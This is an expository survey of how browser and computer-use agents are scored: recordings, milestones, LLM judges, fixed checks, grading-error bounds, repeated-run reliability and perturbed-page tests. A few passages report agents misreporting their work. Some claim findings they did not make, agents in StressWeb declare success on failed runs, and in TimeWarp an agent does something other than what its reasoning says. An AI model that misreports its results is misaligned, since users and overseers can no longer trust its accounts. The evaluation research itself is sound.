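Step scores are well suited to regression tests, which developers run after each change to check that they haven't broken anything. Recordings don't need to be reset between tests, and an agent can't place an order by mistake. By contrast, each WebArena run in *Why Generate a Click?* required resetting six websites and logging in again, and the agent could take up to 25 steps per task. A sudden fall in step success after a software update suggests a fault in the agent, because the recorded pages can't have changed.

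Recordings also reduce the number of runs needed to compare close variants of an agent. *Why Generate a Click?* stored the language model's answer for every recorded step, along with the classifiers' answer wherever their confidence was at least 50%. The score for any confidence threshold from 50% up could then be calculated without running the agent again. On a live website, each threshold would need its own runs, because one different action can lead to a different page.

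The larger number of recorded tasks also makes small differences between agents easier to detect. Based on the rough estimate from Flan-T5, the error in the gap between two agents' step success is about 0.8 points over Mind2Web's 1,013 test tasks. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the error in the gap between two agents that each finish about 30% is around six points if their results are independent. A true difference of three points would usually be detectable on the recordings but not in the live test.

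But two variants with similar designs can behave very differently once they have to work from the results of their own actions. Yang and colleagues trained GUI-Libra-3B with and without written reasoning. The version without it scored slightly higher on Mind2Web steps (43.4% versus 42.7%) but finished only 12.2% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 25.2%. In a model from an earlier stage of training, switching the reasoning off during the test raised Mind2Web step success from 32.0% to 37.1% but lowered AndroidWorld success from 13.0% to 8.7%, or from 15 tasks to 10.

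Part of the disagreement comes from comparing web recordings with phone apps. On AndroidControl's multi-step tasks, which are closer to AndroidWorld, step success fell in both cases, by 7.1 and 1.8 points. Recordings should therefore resemble the intended use as closely as possible. Even so, the 7.1-point fall was little indication that the agent would finish only half as many tasks. Changes to an agent's reasoning or memory need a test in which the agent has to continue from the results of its own mistakes.

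Step scores are most informative for diagnosis, because developers can break them down by type of action. On GUIAct's multi-step tasks, the smaller model got 10.9% of hover actions right on its own and 5.4% with the classifiers. The score fell because a rule let the classifiers hover only over elements labelled as menu items, and no element in GUIAct has that label. A success rate for whole tasks would have shown at most that something was wrong.

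## How a run on a live website is graded

An agent on a live site chooses its own route and may reach pages that the human in the recording never visited. The recording has no correct elements for those pages, so a live run is graded by what it achieved. People can watch the run and judge it, as they did in the 90-task test of GPT-4V and FLAN-T5-XL, but this is slow. Faster methods are to check for intermediate states that every correct run reaches, to have a language model judge the record of the run, or to have a program check the result. All three make mistakes, and their error rates are often as large as the differences in score between agents.

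### Milestones

A milestone is an intermediate state that any correct run must reach. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding top-rated upcoming adventure movies on Rotten Tomatoes. An agent can start from the homepage or a search engine, and it can filter before or after sorting. But it must reach three milestones: opening the page of upcoming movies, filtering by adventure and sorting by popularity. These milestones are still open to some dispute, since an agent that took "top-rated" to mean sorting by score would miss the third.

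A program checks each milestone against the page's address, the element the agent used or the value in a field. Pan and colleagues used the address where they could, because changes in page layout are less likely to affect it than to affect an element's position in the code.

The benchmark started with 780 Mind2Web tasks that mention no specific dates or times. Of these, 96 no longer worked on the live sites, and 142 were ambiguous or had no clear milestones. The remaining 542 tasks have 2,439 milestones, or 4.5 per task. On the 104 test tasks, the best agent in 2024, which ran on GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the milestones and finished 23.1% of the tasks by reaching every milestone in them. If reaching one milestone had been independent of reaching the others, the agent would have finished only about 4% of the tasks, so its failures clustered in some tasks, as errors on recordings do.

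Milestones can help compare agents that finish too few tasks to be ranked by completion alone. Pan and colleagues ran three agents on 40 tasks, both on recordings and on live websites. The agent trained on Mind2Web had the highest step success on recordings, with 44.3% compared to 28.4% for GPT-4 and 15.5% for GPT-3.5. It finished three tasks on live websites and the others finished four each, a difference too small to rank them. But it reached only 25.5% of the milestones, compared to 41.1% for GPT-4 and 35.4% for GPT-3.5.

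An agent can reach most milestones without being close to finishing the task. In the restaurant example, an agent that reserves a table for half past seven could reach three of the four milestones and still have the wrong booking. Checking only the last milestone would be worse, since reaching it proved completion for just 46 of the 104 test tasks. Even if every milestone is required, an agent could apply the right filter, remove it later and still pass, because it gets credit as soon as it reaches a milestone.

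### Strict and loose partial credit

How much partial credit an agent gets depends on how the grader groups the checks. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, show this with KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the live web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has about six checkpoints, such as a finished title slide, which together contain about 25 checks. If a task has $C$ checkpoints, and the agent passes $k_j$ of the $S_j$ checks in checkpoint $j$, the three partial scores are

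$$\text{strict} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}[k_j = S_j], \qquad \text{averaged} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}\frac{k_j}{S_j}, \qquad \text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_j k_j}{\sum_j S_j}$$

The strict score counts only checkpoints with no errors. The other two scores give credit for every check passed, one averaging the results by checkpoint and the other pooling them over the task. Full success requires passing every check.

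| Agent | Full success | Strict | Averaged | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet browser, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5, accessibility tree only | 0% | 20.6% | 41.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, accessibility tree and screenshot | 0% | 16.7% | 42.5% | 39.1% |

The same Comet runs score anywhere from 3% to 70%, depending on the measure. The other two agents also change order, with GPT-5.5 ahead by 3.9 points on the strict measure and behind by about one point on the loose ones. The strict measure is the better guide to whether the work is usable. One of Comet's slide decks scored 54% and 59% on the loose measures but 14% on the strict one, and Gill and colleagues judged it practically unusable.

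Full success requires passing every check, so even small grading errors could hide it. An expert agreed with the grading programs on 82 of 100 sampled checks. If each correct check had a 5% chance, independently, of being wrongly failed, flawless work with 25 checks would pass all of them only 28% of the time. Gill and colleagues made a finished example for every task, and each example passes all its checks, but they had debugged the programs on those same examples.

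### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Milestones need someone to write checks for every task. A judge needs only the task and a record of the run. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built one called WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists its requirements, such as a location and a minimum rating.
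2. The model describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Screenshots that reach a set threshold go on to the next step.
3. The model reads the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

The second step addresses weaknesses in earlier judges. Some were given only the last screenshot, which may not show whether the agent set a filter ten pages earlier. Others were given every screenshot, which can be too many for a model to handle when a run has over a hundred.

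The judge never sees the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues left it out because agents sometimes claim things they didn't find, and such claims had led another judge to pass failed runs. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the official leaderboard, tells entrants to leave the answer out too. The drawback is that an agent can open the right page, report the wrong price and still pass.

WebJudge also restricts how an agent may complete a task. Its instructions, as reproduced in *FocusMem* (2026), require the agent to use the site's sort function when a task asks for the cheapest item. An agent that compared all the prices itself would fail, so grading with a judge can reject valid routes, as grading against a recording can.

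People also graded all 300 runs of each of six agents, with at least two graders per run and a third to settle disagreements. WebJudge's grades, produced using o4-mini, matched theirs on 85.7% of runs. The published scores and agreement rates are enough to calculate how many failed runs WebJudge marked as successful and how many successful runs it marked as failed.

| Agent | Successes, people | Successes, WebJudge | False passes | False failures |
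|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 92 (30.7%) | 90 (30.0%) | 21 | 23 |
| Agent-E | 84 (28.0%) | 81 (27.0%) | 19 | 22 |
| Browser Use | 90 (30.0%) | 78 (26.0%) | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 87 (29.0%) | 72 (24.0%) | 12 | 27 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 169 (56.3%) | 142 (47.3%) | 13 | 40 |
| OpenAI Operator | 184 (61.3%) | 175 (58.3%) | 20 | 29 |

Zheng and colleagues built the SeeAct agent, which here uses GPT-4o. The judge's score for SeeAct differs from the human score by less than a point, but only because 21 false passes nearly cancel 23 false failures. The judge agrees with people on 85.7% of SeeAct's runs, but a judge that failed every run would still agree on 69%.

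Across all six agents, WebJudge marked 23% of the successful runs as failures and 9% of the failed runs as successes. A similar judge built on Qwen3.5-27B was also too strict more often than too lenient. In 150 runs, *StructAgent* (2026) counted 14 false failures and 7 false passes.

The score also depends on the model behind the judge. WebJudge gave SeeAct 39.8% with GPT-4o and 30.0% with o4-mini. Better evidence may help more than a better model. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes a judge that also reads the requests a page sends during the run, which can confirm that a search or filter took effect. On the runs of SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, it reports 97.0% agreement with people for this judge, against 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini.

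### From self-reported scores to human grades

Before Online-Mind2Web, developers mostly reported results on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 websites. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) collected those scores and looked up how each developer had graded the runs.

| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported | How the developer graded it | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people |
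|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | A program, with people rechecking runs it hadn't passed | 30.0% |
| OpenAI Operator | 87% | Not stated | 61.3% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | One person per task | 28.0% |

Browser Use's grading method could only raise its score, because nobody rechecked the passes. But lenient grading can't fully explain the falls in scores, since people graded Agent-E both times and its score still fell 45 points. The tasks also differ. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that searches Google and opens a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

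Akkil and colleagues' own test of Operator stays closer to the original tasks. They revised WebVoyager to remove ambiguous wording and some easy questions, and wrote grading criteria for each task. Their human graders then agreed with each other 95.9% of the time. Operator scored 68.6%, but part of the 18-point drop still comes from the harder questions.

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen to the level WebVoyager's had reached. In April 2026, Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a tracker of published results, listed Browser Use Cloud at 97.0%, GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5%. Steel.dev's later front page, *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, shows the same top three. Browser Use graded its runs with its own judge, and OpenAI used a different one. WebJudge marked 16% of Operator's successful runs as failures. At that rate, an agent that completed every task would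 score 84%, so scores above 90% would be hard to reach with WebJudge.

The top score on Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard is 42.3%, for SeeAct with GPT-5. The group reproduces the results itself but has stopped adding new models, so most of the gap between this score and 97% may reflect newer models and better software rather than differences in grading.

For four agents, Steel.dev lists scores from both people and WebJudge, as published by Yutori, the company that makes one of them.

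| Agent | People | WebJudge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yutori Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | −14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | −11.7 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | −13.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | +4.3 |

Human graders scored Claude 4.0 six points higher than Claude 4.5, while WebJudge scored it 11.6 points lower. WebJudge's errors are larger here than on the six agents of 2025, and its scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

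### Fixed checks

A fixed check is a program written for one task that compares the agent's answer, the page's address or the site's stored data with the expected result. It suits working copies of websites, such as those in WebArena, where the evaluator controls the data. A fixed check grades the same result the same way every time, but it can reject a correct result that its writer didn't foresee.

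AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks, with an expert's verdict on each, so fixed checks can be compared with expert judgment. Xue and colleagues list the success rates according to both.

| Agent | WebArena, experts / checks | VisualWebArena, experts / checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% / 30.8% | 28.3% / 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% / 25.6% | 35.9% / 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% / 29.5% | 21.7% / 17.4% |
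| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% / 18.4% | – |

Every agent scored 4 to 24 points lower on the checks than with the experts. The ranking also changed on WebArena, where GPT-4o was nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL by the experts' grades but four points behind by the checks.

Judges have the opposite weakness on these runs, in that they pass too many that failed. AgentRewardBench tested twelve judges and found that none was best on every benchmark. The best of the earlier judges was right about only 69.8% of the runs it passed. WebJudge with o4-mini reached 82.0%, close to the fixed checks' 83.8%, but it did so by being strict. Its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average, slightly more than the checks' did.

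*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that fixed checks in five benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 of them web runs from AgentRewardBench and 57 desktop runs from OSWorld. Two language models labeled every run, and two groups of people labeled 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. The audit found 23 wrong verdicts (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these the agent had completed the task, and in seven the task was impossible, for example because a CAPTCHA blocked the site. Another five runs were unclear.

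For the web runs alone, the figure is 13 of 93, or 14%. WebArena's checks wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, mostly because they matched answers too literally. WorkArena's checks, which inspect the records in a business system, gave no wrong verdicts in 24 runs.

The other 122 runs were genuine failures. Dong and colleagues classified each one by the earliest error that caused it to fail. Failures to check results or react to them accounted for 39.3%, planning errors for 35.2%, and execution errors for 13.9%. Grounding errors caused only nine failures (7.4%). In one typical case, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page stayed the same.

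This result may differ from the high rate of grounding errors on WebForge because that test allowed several labels per run and used an agent that worked from screenshots alone. The audit's categories are less certain than its verdicts, because the two models agreed only moderately on why a run had failed. AgentRewardBench and its web agents date from 2025, and stronger agents may fail differently.

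The audit included no runs that the benchmarks had passed, so it can't show how often fixed checks pass a failed run. AgentRewardBench suggests that this is common too. There, 83.8% of passes were correct, so about one in six was wrong.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share $p$ of tasks, and a grader passes a share $a$ of the successful runs and a share $b$ of the failed ones. The measured score is

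$$\text{score} = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two agents, the measured gap is the true gap times $(a - b)$. For WebJudge on the six agents of 2025, $a$ was 0.77 and $b$ was 0.09, so a true lead of ten points would appear as about seven. These errors shrink a lead but can't reverse it. A reversal can happen only if the grader's error rates differ between the two agents, as WebJudge's did for Claude 4.0 and 4.5.

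A judge's agreement rate determines the most that grading error can change the measured gap between two agents. If the judge is wrong on 14% of each agent's runs, at worst all its errors favor one agent and count against the other, so only a gap above 28 points is too large for grading error alone to explain. At 97% agreement, the limit is six points.

In practice, a judge's errors partly cancel when two agents are compared. Across the 15 pairs of the six agents, WebJudge's gap differed from the human one by 4.3 points on average (root mean square) and by 8.3 at most, so a gap of about nine points would have been fairly safe from grading error. The choice of tasks introduces roughly another four points of random error for two agents near 60% on 300 tasks, if their results are independent, which raises the threshold to about 12. Even that can be too low, since the gap between the two Claude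 models moved by 17.6 points in Yutori's figures. The top two entries on Steel.dev's list are four points apart, which is below all of these thresholds, and they were graded by different judges.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) regraded 300 pairs of runs from AgentRewardBench under two instructions. Claude 3.7 led Qwen2.5-VL by 8.33 points when the judge was asked whether the task had probably succeeded, but by 1.33 points when it was asked whether the record supported success. The lead was 10.67 points under expert grading and 0.67 under the benchmarks' fixed checks.

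A judge that scores individual agents more accurately doesn't necessarily measure the gaps between them more accurately. Replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini in WebJudge cut the average error in an agent's score from 7.8 points to 3.8. But GPT-4o had scored all six agents too high, so much of its error canceled out when two agents were compared. The typical error in the gap between two agents was 3.8 points with GPT-4o and 4.3 with o4-mini.

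The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to have people grade both agents on a random sample of tasks and use the judge only to correct for the luck of the draw:

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y}_S + \hat{\beta}\,(\bar{Z} - \bar{Z}_S)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_S$ is the human-graded gap on the sample, $\bar{Z}_S$ is the judge's gap on the same sample, and $\bar{Z}$ is the judge's gap on all the tasks. The weight $\hat{\beta}$ depends on how closely the judge's differences follow the human ones. If the judge favors one agent by a constant amount, that bias cancels.

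With 50 expert-graded pairs, the correction reduced the mean squared error by 17% to 37%, depending on the judge and its instructions. But the 95% interval identified the better agent in only 48% to 62% of samples, compared with 41% without the judge. The true lead was 10.67 points, and 50 pairs are too few to detect a lead of that size reliably.

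## Reliability under repeated runs and changed pages

A success rate is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent that finished a task today would finish it again tomorrow. An agent is reliable on a task if it succeeds on every attempt. It is brittle if it fails after a small change that leaves the task the same, such as a moved button or a reworded request. An agent can be both reliable and brittle. For example, an agent that always looks for the search box at the top of the page could succeed every time until the site moves the box to the bottom.

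### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agents C and D each attempt the same 100 tasks five times. Agent C has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt, while agent D always succeeds on 80 of the tasks and always fails on the other 20.

| | Average success | Tasks with no failure in five attempts | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 80% | 33% | almost 100% |
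| Agent D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent C's 33% is 0.8⁵. In general, if $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$ and there are $T$ tasks, the expected share of tasks with $k$ successes in $k$ attempts is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}, \qquad \bar{p}^{\,k} \le R_k \le \bar{p}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average success rate. Agent C is at the lower limit and agent D at the upper one. Agent D suits a user who can learn which tasks to keep away from it. Agent C suits someone who can check the result and try again.

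Researchers can't observe $p_i$, so they estimate $R_k$ from repeated runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard estimate called pass^k. If an agent succeeded on $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the task's score is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ were all successes.

### The same task, run again

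In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran browser agents three times on WebArena. The table shows a plain agent's results on the 187 shopping tasks.

| Model | Average success | Solved in all three runs | Solved in at least one run | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 42.2% | 54.0% | 22 |
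| Qwen 3.6-27B | 46.0% | 38.5% | 54.0% | 29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5% | 27.8% | 46.5% | 35 |

These agents are closer to agent D than to agent C. If Gemini 3 Flash had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved only 11% of them three times in a row. Still, GPT-5.4-mini failed at least once on 35 of the 87 tasks it could solve. The figures exclude failures caused by network or browser crashes, because the researchers reran the affected tasks.

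Average success and success in every run can rank agents differently. With Qwen 3.6-27B, an agent that saves workflows from earlier tasks averaged 41.4% success, and one that saves lessons averaged 39.8%. But the workflow agent solved 62 tasks in all three runs, while the lesson agent solved 64. That two-task difference is too small to show that the ranking really reverses.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks exposes more failures. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld's desktop tasks. It solved about 78% of them at least once but only about 36% all ten times.

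Results may differ between runs because models sample words at random when writing an answer. The same researchers removed this randomness for three smaller models. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three models still failed on some tasks that they had solved in another run.

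Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote each task to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. They drew on the programs that check the results to rewrite the tasks, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what those programs check for.

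An agent's average score can stay the same between runs even when many individual results change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini worked from screenshots and passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result. About 24 went from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass, so the model passed only 44% of the tasks in both runs. *PersonaTrail* (2026) ran two models three times on live websites and found that their average scores had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, but results on individual tasks may still have changed between runs.

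On live websites, an agent may also see a different page on a second run. Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN may show or hide a sport on its homepage depending on the visitor's location, and that some sites show cookie banners only in certain regions. Repeated live runs therefore test reliability and brittleness together. Judges also mark some successful runs as failures. If a judge does this to 23% of successful runs, as WebJudge did, and its errors are independent, an agent that always succeeds would be marked successful five times in a row on only 27% of tasks.

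### Princeton's leaderboard and its reliability scores

Princeton HAL's leaderboard for Online-Mind2Web lists a single run for each of its 22 entries, so it can't show how much an agent's score varies between runs. The scores range from 18.3% to 42.3% because the entries use different models and agent software. GPT-5, for example, scored about ten points lower in Browser Use than in SeeAct.

Some of the order is probably due to chance. The entries in second to eighth place scored between 40.0% and 36.7%. If 17% of the 300 tasks changed result from run to run, as in *ComponentBench*, chance alone would make the gap between two single runs vary by about 2.4 points (one standard deviation), so a rerun could easily reorder those seven entries.

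The group has since turned to measuring reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA, a set of research questions, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Neither set grades clicks on web pages, so the results are only indirect evidence about browser agents. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs, the score is

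$$\text{outcome consistency} = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

This score equals 1 if all the runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. Over many runs, agent D would score 1 and agent C 0.36. With only five runs, agent C would average 0.49, because a few runs often agree by chance.

An agent that fails consistently can have as high an outcome consistency as one that succeeds consistently, so the score alone doesn't measure reliability. On the group's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents. The scores range from 0.55 to 0.87 and replace those in an early version of the paper, whose formula gave zero to any task with mixed results.

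Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability, a score that also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own success. To test robustness to wording, they had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways. On the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy after the rewording.

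Changing a task's details is a harder test. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave agents several instances of each type of task in a business system, varying details such as which record to find. The web agent running on GPT-5.4 completed 69.4% of instances, but it completed every instance for only 15.2% of task types. A user who sees it succeed on one example and then hands over the rest could be badly misled.

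### Falls across the Mind2Web splits

Mind2Web's test splits provided early evidence of brittleness. In Zheng and colleagues' 2024 results, step success fell from 53.5% on new tasks to 38.9% on new domains for FLAN-T5-XL, but only from 40.2% to 36.8% for SeeAct with GPT-4V.

GPT-4V had not been fine-tuned on the recordings, so its fall of 3.4 points roughly indicates how much harder the new-domain tasks were. If the extra difficulty affected both models equally, the other 11 points of FLAN-T5-XL's fall came from losing the advantage of familiar websites. But the splits change the task and the website together, so they can't show whether an agent would fail the same task after its website was redesigned.

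The drops in more recent results are smaller. In *Why Generate a Click?*, the two Qwen3-VL models fine-tuned on Mind2Web scored about two points lower on new domains than on new tasks, and five to six points lower on new websites than on new tasks. The drops may be smaller because the models' original training already included many kinds of web page.

### StressWeb: the same tasks on disrupted pages

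In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed the pages. They generated ten working websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email program, and wrote 149 tasks. Eight models attempted every task on a clean version and six disrupted ones, with up to 100 actions per run. The scores below are the average share of checkpoints passed, so unfinished tasks can earn partial credit.

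| Version | What changes | Agents' score | Agents' actions | People's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Code noise | Hidden decoys and broken-up text in the page's code | 49.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Failed actions | 35% of clicks and text entries do nothing | 46.1% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Visual disorder | Elements are rotated, resized or moved | 45.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 73 | 9.7 |
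| Double-click, with notice | Some buttons need a double-click, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Double-click, no notice | The same, without the explanation | 26.2% | 91 | 7.7 |

Every model scored lower on every disrupted version than on the clean one. People passed every checkpoint on all seven versions, so the tasks could still be completed. When 35% of actions failed, people needed 10.3 actions instead of 7.0, close to the 10.8 (7.0 / 0.65) expected if they simply repeated each failed action until it worked.

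A model's score on the clean sites did not reliably predict how much its score would fall on changed pages. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on the clean sites, 55.5% and 55.0%, but with the double-click notice they scored 29.0% and 39.0%.

The double-click versions caused by far the largest falls, but they are also the least like an ordinary redesign, since few websites require a double-click on a normal button. They are better evidence of how agents adapt to a broken convention than of how they would handle a shop's next redesign. The pop-ups and moved elements are more realistic, and they caused drops of 8 to 11 points. The agents were already struggling on the clean sites, where they needed about 62 actions and people needed seven.

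### TimeWarp: old and new designs of the same site

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested a more familiar kind of change, website redesign. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs with the same content and goals. Designs 1 to 5 follow web styles from the early internet to the present, and design 6 is a plain, minimal layout. The benchmark has 231 goals, 103 of them for testing, and people completed 97.1% of the tasks.

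The table gives success rates for Qwen-3 4B, a small model that read the accessibility tree. The researchers used different designs to train copies of it on successful runs by a stronger agent.

| Training | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
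| Design 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1–5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design raised success there by one point and cut it by nine on the modern design. A developer who tested only on the training design would have seen a slight improvement. The model trained on five designs did almost as well on the sixth, which it had never seen. It also learned from runs on five times as many sites, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

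Scores also depended on how the agent received the page. Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 19.4% and 27.5% across the designs when it used the accessibility tree, and between 2.6% and 21.4% when it used a screenshot with labeled elements. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a site's appearance changes more between eras than its code does. They tested only open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive.

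### Wrong element, wrong operation or poor recovery

Neither benchmark counts failures by element and operation, but the disruptions in StressWeb point to different weaknesses. Visual disorder and code noise, which make the right element harder to find, lower scores by eight and four points respectively. The double-click versions leave the right element in place and change only the required operation, and they lower scores by 23 and 28 points.

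Without a notice, no agent could know in advance that a single click would fail, so these losses seem to come more from poor recovery than from choosing the wrong element. Bai and colleagues found that agents repeated the same action at least twice in a row in 96% of these runs, compared with 58% on the clean sites. One agent repeated an action 92 times. Agents also reported success at the end of runs they had failed, and in the worst case they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

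Ishmam and Marino give examples of failures rather than counts. On the modern news site, agents had to click a magnifying-glass icon before they could use the search box, and they often made errors at this step. In the modern shop, pop-up advertisements interrupted them. The failure the researchers found most striking was that the agent wrote one thing in its reasoning and then did another.

Appearance alone can also change an agent's behavior after a mistake. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents on fifteen simple tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in apps with different colors, fonts and content. UI-TARS, which sees only the screen, did worse with a dark theme and got stuck in nearly twice as many loops. Kimi-VL-3B's average success ranged from 63% to 4% across versions of the apps, but its worst results came from pages in German or with deliberately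 misleading text, which change more than appearance.

### What element and step scores say about brittleness

The Mind2Web splits provide no evidence that an agent is brittle if it often finds the right element but fails the step.

| Model | Element accuracy, new tasks / new domains | Step success, new tasks / new domains | Gap between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 57.1% / 41.4% | 53.5% / 38.9% | 3.6 / 2.5 points |
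| GPT-4V | 46.4% / 42.4% | 40.2% / 36.8% | 6.2 / 5.6 points |

FLAN-T5-XL had the smaller gap between element accuracy and step success, but its scores fell far more on unfamiliar websites. Its gap shrank on new domains because its element accuracy fell while the ratio of step success to element accuracy stayed at 0.94. Using the gap to predict which model would do worse on unfamiliar websites would therefore have given the wrong answer.

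The gap between element accuracy and step success reflects only the agent's operations on the recorded pages. A lower ratio on unfamiliar sites, as with the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B model, is a reason to test the agent on forms with altered labels or formats, but it doesn't show that such changes would make the agent fail.

A high ratio does not guarantee success either. On StressWeb's double-click sites, an agent that clicks the right button once would get full marks against a recording of the clean site, even though the button would not respond.

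Only a perturbation test, which changes the page but keeps the task the same, can show that an agent is brittle. A benchmark with disruptions in every task isn't enough. For example, *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds pop-ups, cookie prompts and delays to the sites it generates, and GPT-5.2 completed 59.5% of the tasks. Without a score on undisturbed copies, we can't tell how many of GPT-5.2's failures the disruptions caused.

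The test also needs repeated runs on the original page. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared three runs on an unchanged desktop with a mixed set of one unchanged run and two runs with cosmetic changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks in all three unchanged runs and 55.7% in the mixed set, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's drop from 45.4% to 41.6% was not significant, and Kimi 2.5's rate barely changed.

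If an agent runs only once before a page changes and once after, ordinary unreliability can look like brittleness. Results in *ComponentBench* changed between runs even though the pages did not.
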